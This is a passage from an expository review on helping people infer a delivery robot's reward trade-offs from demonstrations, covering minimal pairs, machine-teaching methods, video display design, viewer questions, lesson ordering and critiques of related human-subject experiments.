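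In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) use pairs of imagined paths that differ in at most two features, which they suspect makes the differences easier to reason about. They didn't test this with people, because their preferences came from a reward function or a language model. Each path is only a list of feature totals, and some may be physically impossible, so a robot couldn't demonstrate those.

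A designer can also use their test for whether a pair is worth asking about. It finds the lowest and highest values the score difference could have, given what the learner already knows. If both are positive or both are negative, every remaining set of weights predicts the same choice and the pair adds nothing. Suppose a viewer already knows that c is between 2 and 4. For three patches and an eight-step detour, the score difference is 3c − 8, which ranges from −2 to 4, so the viewer can't be sure what the robot will do and the scene is informative. For three patches and a 14-step detour, 3c − 14 ranges from −8 to −2, so the viewer already knows the robot will drive through.

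### Using the fewest demonstrations

Other methods choose demonstrations for a learner that applies the constraint perfectly. Cakmak and Lopes estimate how much of the space of possible weights remains after each candidate demonstration and pick the one that leaves the least. In one of their tasks, an agent can reach its target over low-penalty or high-penalty terrain. Their program chooses a starting point where the longer route over low-penalty terrain is only just worthwhile. This is the same idea as placing a scene near the switch point. In the two tasks on that map, a simulated learner needed about 16 times as many demonstrations to do as well when the starting points were random rather than chosen by the program.

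Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, look for the smallest set of demonstrations that teaches a robot's policy. They call their method *Set Cover Optimal Teaching*, after the problem of choosing the fewest sets that together contain every item on a list. The items here are constraints, and each demonstration covers some of them. The method works as follows:

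1. Work out the robot's best policy and write down the constraints that its choices place on the weights.
2. Remove redundant constraints. For example, c ≥ 2 adds nothing to c ≥ 2.67.
3. Generate demonstrations from every possible starting point and record which of the remaining constraints each one covers.
4. Choose the demonstration that covers the most constraints, then the one that covers the most of those left over, and continue until none remain.

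Choosing greedily like this doesn't always find the smallest possible set. In problems of this kind, though, any given number of demonstrations chosen greedily will cover at least 63% as many constraints as the best set of the same size.

Brown and Niekum compared their method with Cakmak and Lopes's on 20 random grids with eight features. Brown and Niekum's method took about one second and selected an average of 17 single-action demonstrations, after which the learner chose the wrong action in 0.7% of squares. The most thorough version of the older method took nearly three hours and stopped after an average of 8.5 demonstrations, and the learner chose the wrong action in 18.6% of squares. The older method's estimate of the remaining uncertainty is unreliable when there are many features, and it falls to zero if the demonstrations include two tied actions, even if the other weights are still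 largely uncertain.

Set cover is therefore the better method for a computer learner. It keeps the number of demonstrations low by using ones that cover several constraints at once, such as a route that involves mud, steps and a charging station. This conflicts with the design of a minimal pair, which includes only one trade-off. A full set of pairs may therefore need more demonstrations.

Even when the number of demonstrations is the same, set cover does not require their scenes to match. If only mud and steps matter and no scene has more than three patches, two demonstrations are enough to cover both limits, 2.67 and 3.33. One could be in a corridor on the left of the grid and the other on a completely different site, and a person would then have to work out which of the many differences made the robot change its route. *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* makes the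 related criticism that the method assumes a learner who can fully grasp a few subtle examples close to the robot's switch points.

### Choosing what the viewer would not expect

The method Lee and colleagues proposed in 2022 tracks what the viewer probably believes. It starts with a range of weights the viewer might attribute to the robot and samples from it. For each scene and each sampled belief, it plans the path a person with that belief would expect and compares it with the path the robot actually takes. If the two paths have different features, the comparison gives a constraint; otherwise the viewer learns nothing from it. The method chooses the demonstration that would shrink the range of beliefs the most, updates the range and repeats until no demonstration would shrink it further.

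Suppose a viewer has seen the robot take two extra steps to avoid a patch of mud and now considers every value of c from 2 to 10 equally likely. If three sampled beliefs are 3, 5 and 9, the method would evaluate two possible scenes like this:

| Scene | Expected if c = 3 | Expected if c = 5 or 9 | Route taken | Values of c left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 patch, 4-step detour | straight | round | straight | 2 to 4 |
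| 3 patches, 10-step detour | straight | round | straight | 2 to 3.33 |

The scene with one patch leaves a quarter of the original range and the scene with three leaves a sixth, so the method would choose three patches. (The real method measures an area on a sphere, because it handles several weights at once.) But the viewer has just seen a scene with one patch, so the scene with three would change the amount of mud as well as the length of the detour. A designer making a minimal pair would choose the scene with one patch, which changes only the wall, and accept the wider limits.

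Lee and colleagues prefer a demonstration that looks like the previous one only when several are equally informative. An optional part of their method comes closer to isolating a trade-off. It starts with demonstrations that give information about only two features, such as mud and steps, and "masks" the third, the battery, by excluding any demonstration whose constraints involve it. Later demonstrations add the battery.

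The model of the viewer is most useful for choosing the rejected path in a chosen-and-rejected pair. The rejected path should be the long detour for a viewer who expects the robot to go almost any distance to avoid mud, and the straight route for one who thinks it ignores mud. The designer can find out which path to show by asking viewers, before the robot moves, to draw the route they expect.

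## Presenting the pairs and putting them in order

A viewer can watch a well-made pair of videos without comparing them. If the robot goes round the mud in one video and drives through it in another shown ten minutes later, the viewer has to remember the wall in the first to notice that the wall in the second is longer. A good display removes the need to remember, and a well-timed question can make the viewer look for the difference. Most of the evidence on displays and questions comes from schoolchildren learning algebra or engineering, so applying it to robots takes some guesswork.

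### Keeping both demonstrations in view

An equation from a test that Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin (2020) reprint shows what students compare in this research:

5(x + 3) + 6 = 5(x + 3) + 2x

The usual method starts by multiplying out the brackets. A shortcut treats x + 3 as a single object and subtracts 5(x + 3) from both sides, which leaves 6 = 2x.

In 2007, Rittle-Johnson and Star taught methods like these to 70 seventh-grade students. Some compared the usual method with the shortcut, while others studied them one after the other. The students who compared the methods improved more than the others at solving equations and choosing methods flexibly, but not in understanding the underlying concepts. *It pays to compare*, a later study of how students learn to estimate, notes that the experiment had no delayed test and that comparing methods may help only in subjects with clear rules, such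 as algebra.

The experiment supports side-by-side study, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the layout, because the students who saw both methods together were also asked to compare them. The lessons also included prompts to explain. *Comparing Solution Strategies to Promote Algebra Learning and Flexibility* (Rittle-Johnson, Star and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual design of these studies, in which pairs of classmates work through solved examples and answer questions about them.

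Zheng and Gentner (2026) more directly tested the effect of keeping examples in view. They showed 52 five- and six-year-olds pictures of four gardens, one at a time. Two gardens had red soil and grew sick carrots, and two had brown soil and grew healthy ones. One of the gardens with sick carrots also had a broken sprinkler, and the other had a tree that blocked the sun. A child could therefore blame the soil in both gardens, or a different cause in each.

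All the children explained why some carrots were sick, and then saw the gardens again in a memory check. The experimenter left each picture on the table for half of the children, and for the others took it away before showing the next. The children then predicted whether carrots would be healthy in four new gardens, which combined the red soil with harmless objects and the brown soil with the sprinkler or the tree.

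Children who could still see the original gardens made an average of 3.41 of their four predictions according to soil, compared with 1.16 for children who could not. Guessing would give an average of 2, so the children without the pictures mostly blamed the sprinkler and the tree. Forgetting probably doesn't explain the difference, because both groups remembered well which gardens had sick carrots. The children who could see all four pictures apparently noticed a connection that the others missed.

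This was a large effect from a small change, although the participants were young and were looking for something two gardens shared rather than for a difference. Playing two robot videos at once keeps both in view, but the viewer may struggle to follow two moving robots. Zheng and Gentner introduced their gardens one at a time and still got good results when the pictures stayed visible. A designer can likewise play one demonstration, leave its scene and path on the screen, and play the other beside it. The designer can then replay both together.

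### Making the scenes line up

In *Rapid Learning in a Children's Museum via Analogical Comparison*, Gentner, Levine and colleagues (2015) studied how closely two examples should match. At the Chicago Children's Museum, families built model skyscrapers that often wobbled because the children didn't know to add a diagonal brace. The researchers randomly assigned children aged six to eight to see one of two pairs of model buildings, or no pair, before building their own.

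In the easy-to-align pair, the buildings had the same height, width and structure. One had two diagonal pieces inside where the other had two horizontal pieces. In the hard-to-align pair, one building again had diagonal pieces, but the buildings also had different widths and one had beams sticking out. Each child predicted which building was stronger and then wiggled both to find out. The activity took two or three minutes.

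Later, each child tried to steady a wobbly frame with a single beam. The odds of placing it diagonally were about 2.7 times higher after the easy-to-align pair than after the hard-to-align pair, and about 4.4 times higher than with no training. The hard-to-align pair gave no significant advantage over no training. Northwestern University's *Wobbly No More* (2015) reports that more than 80% of eight-year-olds succeeded after the easy-to-align pair and 60% after the hard-to-align pair, while untrained eight-year-olds did no better than chance.

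The skyscraper results were less clear. Among the 91 children the researchers could film, 8 of 30 placed a diagonal brace without help after the easy-to-align pair, 12 of 31 after the hard-to-align pair, and 2 of 30 without training. Both pairs helped, and the difference between them was not significant. Gentner and colleagues give more weight to the repair task because the children did it alone. They left out eight children who still chose the wrong building after wiggling both. Untrained children had no such check, so the exclusion may have slightly exaggerated the benefit of training.

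The easy-to-align pair was close to a minimal pair, so its advantage could have come from the buildings being easier to match or from having fewer differences to choose between. Gentner and colleagues favour the first explanation but do not rule out the second. They cite experiments in which adults found differences faster in easily aligned pairs, even when the number of differences could not explain it. A robot designer can use the result with the buildings without knowing which explanation is right, because two scenes that differ in only one wall are easy to align and have only one difference to find.

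### Turning a pair into a video

The camera should show both scenes from the same position, at the same scale and with the robot travelling in the same direction. If the robot moves from left to right, putting one scene directly above the other lines up the two walls and the two patches of mud. If one scene were mirrored, the viewer would have to reverse it mentally before seeing which wall is longer, even though the mirrored scene is mathematically identical.

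Both videos should start with the robot on the same square and run at the same speed. Suppose the robot takes one step per second and the mud is halfway along the six-step straight route. In the original two-situation pair, the runs can be identical for the first two seconds. On the third step, the robot turns aside in one scene and drives into the mud in the other. Briefly pausing both videos there would draw attention to the decision. Slowing the shorter video so that both finish together would hide how long the detour takes.

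Even with synchronized videos, the viewer could compare the eight steps in one scene with the six in the other, instead of comparing the routes available within each scene. In the scene with the longer wall, the robot refused a ten-step route that neither video shows. A faint line for the refused route in each scene, with its totals, makes the choice clear:

| Scene | Route the robot takes | Route it refuses |
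|---|---|---|
| Short wall | 8 steps, no mud | 6 steps, 1 patch of mud |
| Long wall | 6 steps, 1 patch of mud | 10 steps, no mud |

Drawing the two paths on top of each other works well for a chosen-and-rejected pair, because both paths belong to the same scene. Booth and colleagues describe a display by Zhou and colleagues that superimposes semi-transparent images of different environments along with the robot's paths through them. But separate scenes are safer for the two-situation pair, because in an overlay the short wall would disappear inside the long one and the viewer could not tell which path belonged with which wall.

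The label on a rejected path should stay on screen throughout the video, for anyone who sees a still image or starts watching halfway through. A solid line can mark the path the robot takes and a dashed line the path it rejects, with the words "takes" and "does not take" beside them. Only the path the robot takes should have a moving robot on it.

The display can also highlight what changed. *Supporting Co-Adaptive Machine Teaching through Human Concept Learning and Cognitive Theories* (Gebreegziabher, Glassman and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for people who teach a program to label text. The tool shows an altered version of a text the person has already labelled, with the unchanged words in grey and the changed words in black. In a study with 18 participants, people labelled text more efficiently with the tool and reported that it helped them understand the program. A robot video could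 similarly fade everything except the extra square of wall. The designer may want to ask viewers what differs before highlighting the wall, so that they have a chance to find it themselves.

### Questions for the viewer

Showing two demonstrations together doesn't guarantee that anyone will compare them. In another experiment, Zheng and Gentner gave 26 five- and six-year-olds the version of the garden task in which the pictures stayed in view, but did not ask why the carrots were sick until the end. These children made an average of 2.15 predictions based on soil, about as many as they would have made by guessing, while the earlier children who had to explain made 3.41. This suggests that children need a reason to use the pictures they can see. The evidence is weaker than the comparison between pictures in view and pictures removed, because the researchers tested these groups at different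 times instead of randomly assigning children to them.

"Why" questions help adults too. Edwards and colleagues (2019) asked people to learn the difference between two kinds of imaginary robot. Body shape was easy to notice but sorted only 75% of the robots correctly, while the less obvious foot shape sorted all of them. Participants asked to explain why robots belonged to one kind or the other discovered the foot rule more often than participants asked to compare the robots. Those who explained also reported doing more comparing than those told to compare. Asking for an explanation seems to give people a reason to compare.

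Asking viewers a "why" question can't make up for a poorly matched pair. Hoyos and Gentner (2017) asked six-year-olds why a braced building was stronger than an unbraced one. Children who saw two similar buildings were more likely to identify the brace, while those who saw buildings that were hard to align mostly mentioned the overall shape or other surface differences. If the delivery robot's scenes have different colours, camera angles and layouts, viewers will probably mention whatever difference is easiest to see.

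More specific questions may help people who don't compare without prompting. Four-year-olds usually failed the garden task even with the pictures in view, averaging 1.29 out of four. Other four-year-olds saw the gardens together, with matching soils beside each other, and answered "What's alike about these two gardens?" for each kind of soil. They averaged 3.00. The pictures were also arranged differently, so the improvement can't be credited to the question alone. The groups' spoken explanations at the end did not differ significantly.

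With a minimal pair, the useful question is what changed, since nearly everything else is the same. Asking it also shows whether the viewer has noticed the longer wall before anyone explains its effect.

The designer can stop the video at the start of the long-wall scene and ask the viewer to predict which route the robot will take. Before wiggling the buildings, the children in the museum predicted which was stronger, but every child who saw a pair did this, so the experiment doesn't show whether predicting helped. Predictions are still useful in robot demonstrations because they reveal what the viewer currently believes. For instance, the viewer described earlier, who considers every trade-off from 2 to 10 steps per patch equally likely, would give the robot a 75% chance of going round.

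For the two-situation pair, the questions could go in this order:

1. After the short-wall scene has played and the long-wall scene has appeared, ask "Which way will the robot go this time?"
2. After the robot has driven through the mud, ask "What is different about this scene?"
3. With both paths still on the screen, ask "Why did the robot go round before but not now?"

The "why" question should come after both demonstrations. The psychologist Tania Lombrozo argues that people who try to explain something prefer explanations that cover many cases. That preference helps when people have seen both routes, but after only one detour it could lead them to the rule that the robot always avoids mud.

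### Stating the trade-off in words

A short statement of the trade-off should follow these questions, for the reasons that the experiments on memory and density suggest. The museum study gives some further evidence that words help. In 64 of the 91 filmed families, a parent used a word about diagonals, such as "brace" or "criss-cross", while the family built its skyscraper. The odds that a child later repaired the wobbly frame correctly were about seven times higher if a parent had used such a word. Parents chose their own words, so families who talked about braces may have differed in other ways, but the relationship remained after the researchers accounted for the child's age, sex and training.

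Words may matter most when the examples are hard to compare. Of the 12 children who placed a diagonal brace after seeing the hard-to-align buildings, 10 had first heard a parent use such a word. Of the 8 who placed one after seeing the easy-to-align pair, only 2 had. These numbers are too small to prove anything, but they fit the idea that a good pair needs less explanation.

The caption for the delivery robot could be "The robot will take two extra steps to stay out of one patch of mud, but not four," which is exactly what the pair demonstrates. The shorter caption "The robot avoids mud" would be wrong, because the robot crosses the mud in the long-wall scene. If viewers need to know exactly where the robot's choice switches, the designer can add that it happens at three extra steps.

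It may also help to name the trade-off and use the same name in later scenes. Zheng and Gentner note that giving two things the same label encourages children to compare them. Mentioning the robot's "mud limit" in the captions for two different sites can prompt viewers to look for what the sites have in common, which is otherwise easy to miss when one has a wall beside a path and the other has a row of parked trucks.

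### Starting with one plain demonstration

Comparison is harder for people who don't yet understand either of the things they are comparing. In their 2017 review of five classroom experiments, Rittle-Johnson and colleagues report that comparing solution methods generally made students more flexible, but improved their understanding and their ability to solve equations mainly if they already knew something about one of the methods. Their 2009 experiment with Durkin suggests that novices may not benefit from comparing two unfamiliar methods.

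A student who knows one method of solving an equation can use it as a reference for a second, but a student who knows neither must work out each step of both while looking for the connection between them. Similarly, a viewer who doesn't know where the robot is going, or that the brown squares are mud, can't use its detour around the mud to interpret its drive through it.

The four-year-olds in the garden experiment seem to point the other way, since they knew less than the older children but did well once the comparison became easier. The pictures they compared were simple, though, and the experimenter named the soil and the object in each one. Gentner and colleagues also argue that even children with little knowledge can match two examples that look very similar. A novice therefore doesn't always need to avoid comparison. The designer can use a close pair after making sure that the viewer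 understands what each scene contains.

A single plain demonstration is a good start for viewers who don't know the robot's task, can't identify the objects on the grid or don't understand how the robot moves. The designer can check what viewers know by asking, "What is the robot trying to do, and what might get in its way?" A viewer who answers that the robot is delivering a package and might have to cross mud can begin with a pair.

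The plain demonstration should contain no trade-off. The robot picks up its package and drives six steps over clear ground to the destination. Booth and colleagues report Sequeira and Gervasio's finding that people often anchor their view of a robot's abilities on their first experiences with it. If the first video shows a detour round mud, the viewer may start by overestimating how strongly the robot avoids it. The teaching sequence that Booth and colleagues recommend begins with repetition, so a viewer who is still unsure can watch the plain demonstration again.

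Experienced viewers need less preparation. The sixth-grade pupils who partly understood altitudes gained almost nothing from seeing each aspect vary separately. An engineer who already knows that the robot trades off mud against steps may also be ready for harder scenes.

### A lesson about the delivery robot

The lesson below covers two trade-offs in eight scenes. It opens with the plain demonstration. The designer pairs this scene with a copy that adds a patch of mud, then pairs the muddy scene with a copy that has a longer wall.

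| Step | Scenes | What the robot does | What the viewer can infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Lower limit on mud | Clear ground, then 1 patch of mud with a way round that adds 2 steps | Straight, then round | A patch is at least as bad as 2 steps |
| 2. Upper limit on mud | The muddy scene again, then a longer wall so that the way round adds 4 steps | Round, then through | A patch is at most as bad as 4 steps |
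| 3. A different-looking site | 3 patches with a way round that adds 8 steps, then 10 | Round, then through | A patch is as bad as 2.67 to 3.33 steps |
| 4. A second trade-off | No mud, and a charging station that adds 2 steps to the journey, then 4 | Recharges, then goes straight | A recharge is worth 2 to 4 steps |
| 5. Both together | Two equally long routes, one clear and the other with 1 patch of mud and a charging station | Crosses the mud and recharges | A recharge is worth at least 1 patch |

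The scene on clear ground shows that the robot normally takes the straight route, so the viewer can attribute the detour to the mud. It gives no information about the size of the penalty for mud. If the viewer needs help imagining the alternative, the chosen-and-rejected display can also show the dry detour and the straight muddy route in the second scene.

The layout in the third step should look different from the earlier ones. For example, the robot might travel down the screen instead of across it, past parked trucks instead of a wall. The two demonstrations in the pair should differ only in the length of the detour. If three patches are hard to keep track of, the designer can first repeat the one-patch pair in the new layout.

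The charging station adds 3.5 points and each extra step subtracts one. The robot therefore visits the station when the detour is two steps, for a net gain of 1.5 points, but drives straight on when it is four, because the visit would lose half a point. The viewer can infer that a recharge is worth between two and four steps, but not whether it is worth more than a patch of mud. If a patch is as bad as three steps, the robot would stay out of the mud for a recharge worth two steps but go through it for one worth four.

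The last step is informative because of that uncertainty. The robot takes the muddy route, which shows that a recharge is worth at least as much as the penalty for a patch. The viewer can therefore raise the lower limit on the value of a recharge from 2 steps to 2.67. But the robot prefers that route by only half a point. Under the earlier rule for imperfect agents, a robot that sometimes makes mistakes would choose it only about 62% of the time, so this scene suits only a reliable robot.

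After this, the scenes can vary mud, steps and charging stations together. Suppose reaching a station means crossing one patch of mud and taking two extra steps. The mud is at least as bad as 2.67 steps, so the detour is at least as bad as 4.67, while a recharge is worth at most 4. Going there would leave the robot at least 0.67 steps worse off under any trade-offs the viewer still considers possible, so the viewer has enough information to predict that the robot will skip the station. A viewer who gets this right has combined both trade-offs instead of remembering a path.

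### How much support the order has

Starting with close pairs and moving on to different-looking ones has the best support. Gentner and colleagues cite experiments by Goldstone and Son in which college students were better at transferring what they had learned when the examples began as concrete, similar pairs and became more abstract. They also describe *progressive alignment*, in which young children recognize a less obvious match after seeing very similar examples. Booth and colleagues cite a study of statistical word problems in which students did best with several examples that had different surface details but the same structure. None of these experiments used robots, but they included both children and adults.

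According to variation theory, the two trade-offs should be taught separately before they are combined. The experiments on Cantonese tones and the altitudes of triangles provide some evidence for this order, mostly from people new to the material. Robotics researchers have tested a related idea by introducing features gradually.

Only theory supports putting the lower limit before the upper one. In *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*, Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) plan a similar lesson for the delivery robot. It begins with a lower limit on the penalty for mud, adds an upper limit, moves on to recharging, and finally covers all three features. They base the lesson on the *zone of proximal development*, psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn best from tasks just beyond what they can already do. Each demonstration is supposed to add one constraint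 to what the viewer already knows.

The reverse order might work equally well. A viewer who first saw the robot drive through mud to avoid four extra steps would know only that the penalty for mud was no more than four steps, and might conclude that the robot ignored mud. Seeing the robot take the detour would then correct that impression. Since either demonstration can anchor the viewer's beliefs, showing the two close together probably matters more than their order.

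Lee and colleagues also put tests between the lessons. After the demonstrations about mud, for example, the viewer predicts the robot's route in a scene that looks different and has more visual clutter. If the answer is wrong, the robot shows the correct route, gives another demonstration aimed at the mistake, and tests the viewer again. Lee and colleagues cite research on the *testing effect*: people remember more when they spend part of their study time answering questions. In the five-step lesson, a test would fit best after the upper-limit step and again before the step that combines the two trade-offs.

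### Alternating between outcomes

The order also determines which scenes appear next to each other. The designer could show several scenes where the robot goes round the mud and then several where it drives through it, or alternate between the two. Psychologists call these *blocked* and *interleaved* orders, and have compared them mainly in studies of category learning.

In a 2008 experiment, Kornell and Bjork showed people six landscapes by each of 12 artists. They showed all six paintings in a row for half the artists and alternated paintings by different artists for the rest. Participants later recognized new paintings by an artist more accurately if that artist's work had alternated with other work.

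Alternating the artists also puts more time between paintings by the same person, so the benefit might have come from that delay. Kang and Pashler (2012) tested this with paintings by three artists, adding a condition that showed each artist's paintings consecutively with extra time between them. Alternating the artists helped, but the extra time didn't. They concluded that alternating categories makes the differences between them easier to notice. A long title card or talk between the two robot demonstrations in a pair might therefore weaken the comparison.

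Brunmair and Richter (2019), in *Similarity matters*, combined 59 studies in a meta-analysis. Interleaving improved learning by an average of 0.42 standard deviations. If scores follow a normal distribution, someone in the middle of the interleaved group would do better than about 66% of the blocked group. The average conceals large differences between materials:

| Material | Advantage of interleaving, in standard deviations |
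|---|---|
| Paintings | 0.67 |
| Mathematical tasks | 0.34 |
| Words | −0.39 |

For words, a blocked order worked better. Interleaving had no significant average effect in studies of explanatory texts and tastes. It helped more when the categories were similar, when the examples within each category varied, and when the material was complex. Brunmair and Richter think this pattern best fits a theory of attention in which people notice differences when categories alternate and similarities when examples of one category appear together.

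The scenes where the robot goes round and the scenes where it drives through can look almost identical, so the viewer needs to find the detail that separates them. This favours alternating between the two outcomes, which a two-situation pair does automatically. The same reasoning applies to comparing old and new versions of the robot's software, because the viewer has to notice how two similar robots differ.

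Viewers can easily tell the two trade-offs apart by whether a scene has a charging station, so there is less reason to alternate between mud and recharging at the beginning. It is harder to recognize that the robot applies the same limit on mud at different sites. Keeping the mud pairs together should help viewers see this similarity. The recharging pairs can come next, followed by mixed scenes. This order extends the attention theory, since a robot's trade-offs are not categories in the sense these experiments used.

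Viewers who choose their own order could split up the pairs. *Why do learners underutilize interleaving* reports two experiments, with 190 and 134 participants, on why people rarely choose to alternate between categories that are easy to confuse, such as lookalike mushrooms. Learners tend to study one category at a time to find what its members share, although alternating would help them see how the categories differ. A menu that lists "detours" and "drives through mud" separately would encourage viewers to watch one kind of clip at a time, so each menu item should play a complete pair.

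## Experiments with people learning from robot demonstrations

The experiments described here tested ideas related to minimal pairs, such as showing a wrong movement beside the right one, putting similar scenes next to each other, or introducing features gradually. Their results are mixed, and several found no detectable effect. None directly tested minimal pairs, meaning two demonstrations that differ in a single trade-off and match in everything else. A direct test would show two groups of people the same number of robot demonstrations, as minimal pairs for one group and unmatched for the other, and then ask both groups to predict what the robot does in new places.

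### A wrong movement beside the right one

In *Varying How We Teach* (2023), Horter, Glassman and colleagues ran a small online study to follow up Booth and colleagues' suggestion that people should see contrasting robot movements before a test. They describe the study as preliminary.

The researchers programmed a robot arm to reach the same point in three ways. One resembled human movement. The other two turned the joints one at a time, starting from either the wrist or the shoulder. Participants had to learn to recognize the wrist-first movements, which the researchers expected to be the hardest to predict.

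Each of the six test questions showed three videos, one for each way of moving, in which the arm started and finished in the same positions. Participants had to choose the one that matched how the robot moves. Before the test, 19 people watched 14 videos of wrist-first movements to different targets. Another 21 watched seven pairs of videos, each showing a wrist-first movement, marked as correct, beside a shoulder-first movement to the same target. A third group of 18 had no teaching.

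The untaught group was right only 2.0% of the time, far below the 33% expected from guessing, because 89.9% of its answers picked the human-like movement. The other two groups did much better:

| Teaching | All questions | Positions seen in training | New start or end position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct movements only | 52.4% | 57.1% | 50.0% |
| Correct and wrong movements side by side | 70.2% | 65.8% | 72.4% |

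The overall gain from contrast is about 18 percentage points, but it is not statistically significant. The reported p-value of 0.08 appears to come from a one-sided test, which checks only whether contrast helps. A two-sided test would give about 0.16, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain is roughly −7 to 43 points.

For new positions, the researchers report a significant benefit (p = 0.01). This p-value also looks one-sided, and the calculation seems to count each of the 40 people twice, once for new starting positions and once for new end positions, as if the 80 results were independent. A person who does well on one kind of question will probably do well on the other, so this exaggerates the evidence. With one score per person, a two-sided test would give a p-value of about 0.02 if the two kinds of score were unrelated, and about 0.11 if they were identical.

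The group sizes may also be swapped. A score of 70.2% fits 80 correct answers out of the 114 that 19 people would give, but no whole number of correct answers from 21 people produces it. The other percentages also fit the swapped sizes. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, and it makes little difference to the conclusions.

The choice of wrong answers in the test matters more. Someone who had learned only that this robot doesn't move like a person could rule out the human-like video, guess between the other two and score 50%. The group that saw only correct movements scored about that. The shoulder-first movement was one of the wrong options in every question, and the contrast group had already seen it seven times as the wrong half of a pair. They may have learned to reject that movement without understanding the correct one any better. The test would have been fairer with a wrong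 movement that neither group had seen. The contrast group did see only half as many correct movements as the other group, which counts in its favour.

The videos resembled chosen-and-rejected pairs, since each showed two ways of getting from the same start to the same end. But the two ways differed in the order in which the joints moved, which is not a trade-off between features of a reward function. A viewer can see that order by watching one video closely, whereas no single video shows how many steps the delivery robot would take to avoid a patch of mud. Contrast could therefore help either more or less with trade-offs than it did here.

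### Similar scenes in succession

The two online experiments in *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) did involve trade-offs. In them, 162 people learned about a robot in three simple grid games, including a version of the delivery task. The researchers told participants which features mattered but not their weights. They also replaced objects such as mud with plain coloured shapes so that participants could not rely on their existing ideas about those objects. After watching each game's demonstrations, participants entered the route they thought the robot would take in six new scenes.

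Two of the six scenes were easy, two were medium and two were hard. In an easy scene, many different weights lead to the same route, so a rough idea of the trade-off is enough. For example, if one patch of mud lies on the direct route and the way round adds 20 steps, anyone who thinks a patch is less bad than 20 extra steps will correctly expect the delivery robot to drive through. With three patches and ten extra steps, only someone who thinks a patch is less bad than 3.33 extra steps will get it right. Participants found the best route in 89% of easy scenes, 68% of medium ones and 36% of hard ones.

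In the second experiment, 108 people watched five demonstrations for each game. For half of the people, the researchers chose scenes that looked like the previous scene and had little clutter, such as extra mud away from the robot's path. For the other half, they chose cluttered scenes that looked unlike each other. The first group found the best route in 45% of the hard scenes and the second group in 31%. Each person faced six hard scenes across the three games, so the groups averaged about 2.7 and 1.9 correct answers. Scores on easy and medium scenes did not differ significantly, and neither did overall scores (p = 0.13).

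This is encouraging for minimal pairs, because the benefit appeared where people needed the most precise idea of the trade-off. But the researchers deliberately made the comparison group's demonstrations worse. The result therefore shows that similar, tidy scenes are better than dissimilar, cluttered ones, but not how they compare with scenes chosen without regard to appearance. It also doesn't show whether similarity or tidiness made the difference, because the two always changed together. The similar scenes weren't necessarily minimal pairs either, because the program picked the available scene that most resembled the last one, and several details could still differ.

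People who saw the similar, tidy scenes reported more mental effort and puzzlement than the others, which surprised the researchers. The researchers attributed this partly to vaguely worded questions, since one participant explained a high effort rating by saying it was hard to remember that they could quit a game.

Participants' comments suggested another possible cause. They could not go back to an earlier demonstration, and some mistook two similar scenes for one scene in which the robot behaved differently each time. Any minimal pair shown in sequence carries this risk. For example, a viewer who misses the extra square of wall could reasonably think the delivery robot is inconsistent.

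For future work, the researchers suggest showing two demonstrations of the delivery task side by side. In one, the robot gives up because there is too much mud on its path. In the other, the path has one fewer patch of mud and the robot completes the delivery. A bright border would mark the extra patch in the first scene and the spot where it is missing in the second. The two demonstrations would be a minimal pair, but the researchers did not test them.

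### Demonstrations with more information

The first experiment in the same 2021 paper compared demonstrations by how narrowly they limited the robot's possible weights. The 54 participants saw two or three demonstrations for each game. One group saw the most informative set, which the researchers selected with Brown and Niekum's set cover method, and the other two saw demonstrations with medium or low information.

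Participants found the best route in 61% of scenes after the most informative demonstrations, 65% after the medium ones and 67% after the least informative ones, whereas a learner who drew every possible conclusion from a demonstration would have done best with the most informative set. The differences were not significant, and with only 18 people in each group the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Participants also tended to rate the demonstrations as less informative when they contained more information in the mathematical sense (correlation −0.28, p = 0.04).

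The researchers think people struggled to take in so much at once and would have benefited from examples that an ideal learner would find redundant. Designers therefore have some reason to prefer the one-patch pair to a huge scene, even though the scene sets narrower limits.

The second experiment is harder to interpret because it also varied the order of the demonstrations. One group saw them from least to most informative, another saw the same ones in reverse, and a third saw only highly informative ones. On hard scenes, the third group scored 46% and the first group scored 34% (p = 0.05). On easy and medium scenes, the third group did slightly worse than the other two, though not significantly.

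| Order of demonstrations | Easy scenes | Medium scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing information | 89% | 69% |
| Decreasing information | 89% | 69% |
| High information only | 85% | 62% |

People may simply have done better on scenes that resembled the demonstrations they had watched, and the researchers suspect that some were copying routes. It made almost no difference whether the easier demonstrations came first or last. However, the researchers doubt that their measure clearly ordered the demonstrations by difficulty for people, because it compares the robot's route with alternatives that people may never consider. The experiment is therefore weak evidence at most against lessons that progress from easy to hard.

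### Surprising demonstrations and gradual features

In 2022, Lee and colleagues recruited 216 people to test their method of choosing demonstrations that contradict what a viewer probably expects. They removed four participants whose scores were unusually low and analysed the other 212. A comparison group saw demonstrations chosen by the 2021 method. Participants again learned three games and predicted routes in easy, medium and hard scenes, but this time they could rewatch the demonstrations before the test.

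Surprising demonstrations raised scores in hard scenes (44%, compared with 37% for other participants, p = 0.048) but lowered them in easy scenes (83%, compared with 90%, p = 0.002). Each difference was less than half a scene out of six, and overall scores did not differ significantly. People who saw the surprising demonstrations reported more mental effort, rewatched them slightly more often and took longer to make each prediction.

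The experiment also tested the method's optional masking step. Some participants met the third feature only in later demonstrations, while others could meet all three from the beginning. This is the closest any of these studies came to teaching one trade-off at a time, and the gradual approach had no detectable effect on scores overall (p = 0.18). The scores for the four combinations show a more complicated pattern:

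| Demonstrations | Features | Easy scenes | Hard scenes | All scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier method | all from the start | 91% | 39% | 67% |
| Earlier method | gradual | 88% | 35% | 66% |
| Surprising | all from the start | 75% | 42% | 63% |
| Surprising | gradual | 91% | 45% | 68% |

In easy scenes, surprising demonstrations lowered scores only for people who could encounter all three features from the start. These people scored 75%, significantly lower than each of the other groups. A demonstration that defies expectations about several features at once may confuse people about basic points, such as whether mud is good or bad, and starting with two features may prevent this.

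That explanation would favour isolating a trade-off, but the evidence for it is weak. The effect of introducing features gradually did not vary significantly with scene difficulty, so the result depends on a single group's score. That group also saw somewhat different demonstrations, because the researchers chose less informative ones for it in two of the three games to give every group the same number. The gradual version of the surprising demonstrations also took the most effort, with a median rating of 3 out of 5, compared with 2 in each of the other groups.

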